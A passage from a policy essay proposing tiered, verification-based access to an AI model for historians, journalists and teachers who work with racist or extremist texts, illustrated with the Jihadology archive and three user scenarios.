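Zelin's website, Jihadology, offers limited evidence of how much restricting access achieves. The site added password protection in 2019 after the British government pressed for changes over claims that jihadists were exploiting it. Zelin cites three studies of Arabic and English material on Telegram and Twitter, which suggest that this concern was misplaced. He has an interest in defending the site, but the finding is plausible because jihadist groups distribute their own propaganda.

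Verification can't reveal motives either, since an extremist may hold a university post or a press card. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Zelin asked survey respondents for their employer and an institutional email address, which helped him exclude the extremists who replied, but impostors who wanted access to a tool would probably try harder.

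Verifying users makes more sense for some tasks than for racism or extremism as whole subjects. A terrorist manual may contain attack plans as well as propaganda, and a model that writes thousands of new hateful messages gives a propagandist material that an archive doesn't have.

### A three-tier scheme

The following scheme is one way to apply these lessons. It puts as much as possible in the first tier, which requires no proof of identity.

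| Tier | Check | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, for adults | Translating, summarising and labelling hateful text that the user supplies; restoring damaged words; detailed history of atrocities |
| 2 | Evidence of relevant work, reviewed by a person | Filters that report scores without blocking, for large collections; human review before any suspension |
| 3 | Identity and a specific project | Close analysis of attack manuals; new hateful text for testing detection systems |

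No tier would allow sexual content involving minors or working instructions for weapons. Someone who lost a higher tier would return to the first, keep their saved work, and be able to appeal to a person who could restore access. The second tier borrows from Telegram's list to reduce the fear of losing an account. The third would require OpenAI to change its rules on new hateful text and past attacks.

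A historian in Nairobi might have 3,000 letters by colonial settlers, many of them racist. In the first tier, she could translate any letter by pasting it in. To process the whole collection with a script, she would apply for the second tier, which would leave no letter out and show her which ones a filter would have blocked. If her university had no account with the company, she would send a link to her staff page and two articles. While she waited, she could start on the letters one at a time. She would need the third tier only for something unusual, such as generating fake letters to test a program that detects forgeries.

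A freelance reporter with a leaked chat log from a neo-Nazi group and a deadline that evening could not wait a day to be verified. In the first tier, the AI translates the log and marks a gap where one member posted instructions for a bomb. The reporter can write that the group shared such instructions without having a copy himself, and can ask an explosives expert whether they would have worked. This work should also stay in the first tier because he may not want his name attached to the leak. If he covers extremists for months, he can apply for the second tier to protect his account, using his published stories as evidence, but a company would have to trust a freelancer whose best work may have appeared under someone else's byline.

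A schoolteacher preparing a lesson on lynching needs only the first tier. She pastes in a 1916 newspaper report and gets a full summary, including the worst details, so that she can decide what her class should read. Her pupils use a separate chatbot with stricter settings. If her account belongs to the school, the school has to switch on the first tier for its staff. It can do this without giving the AI company anyone's name, because it already knows who its teachers are.
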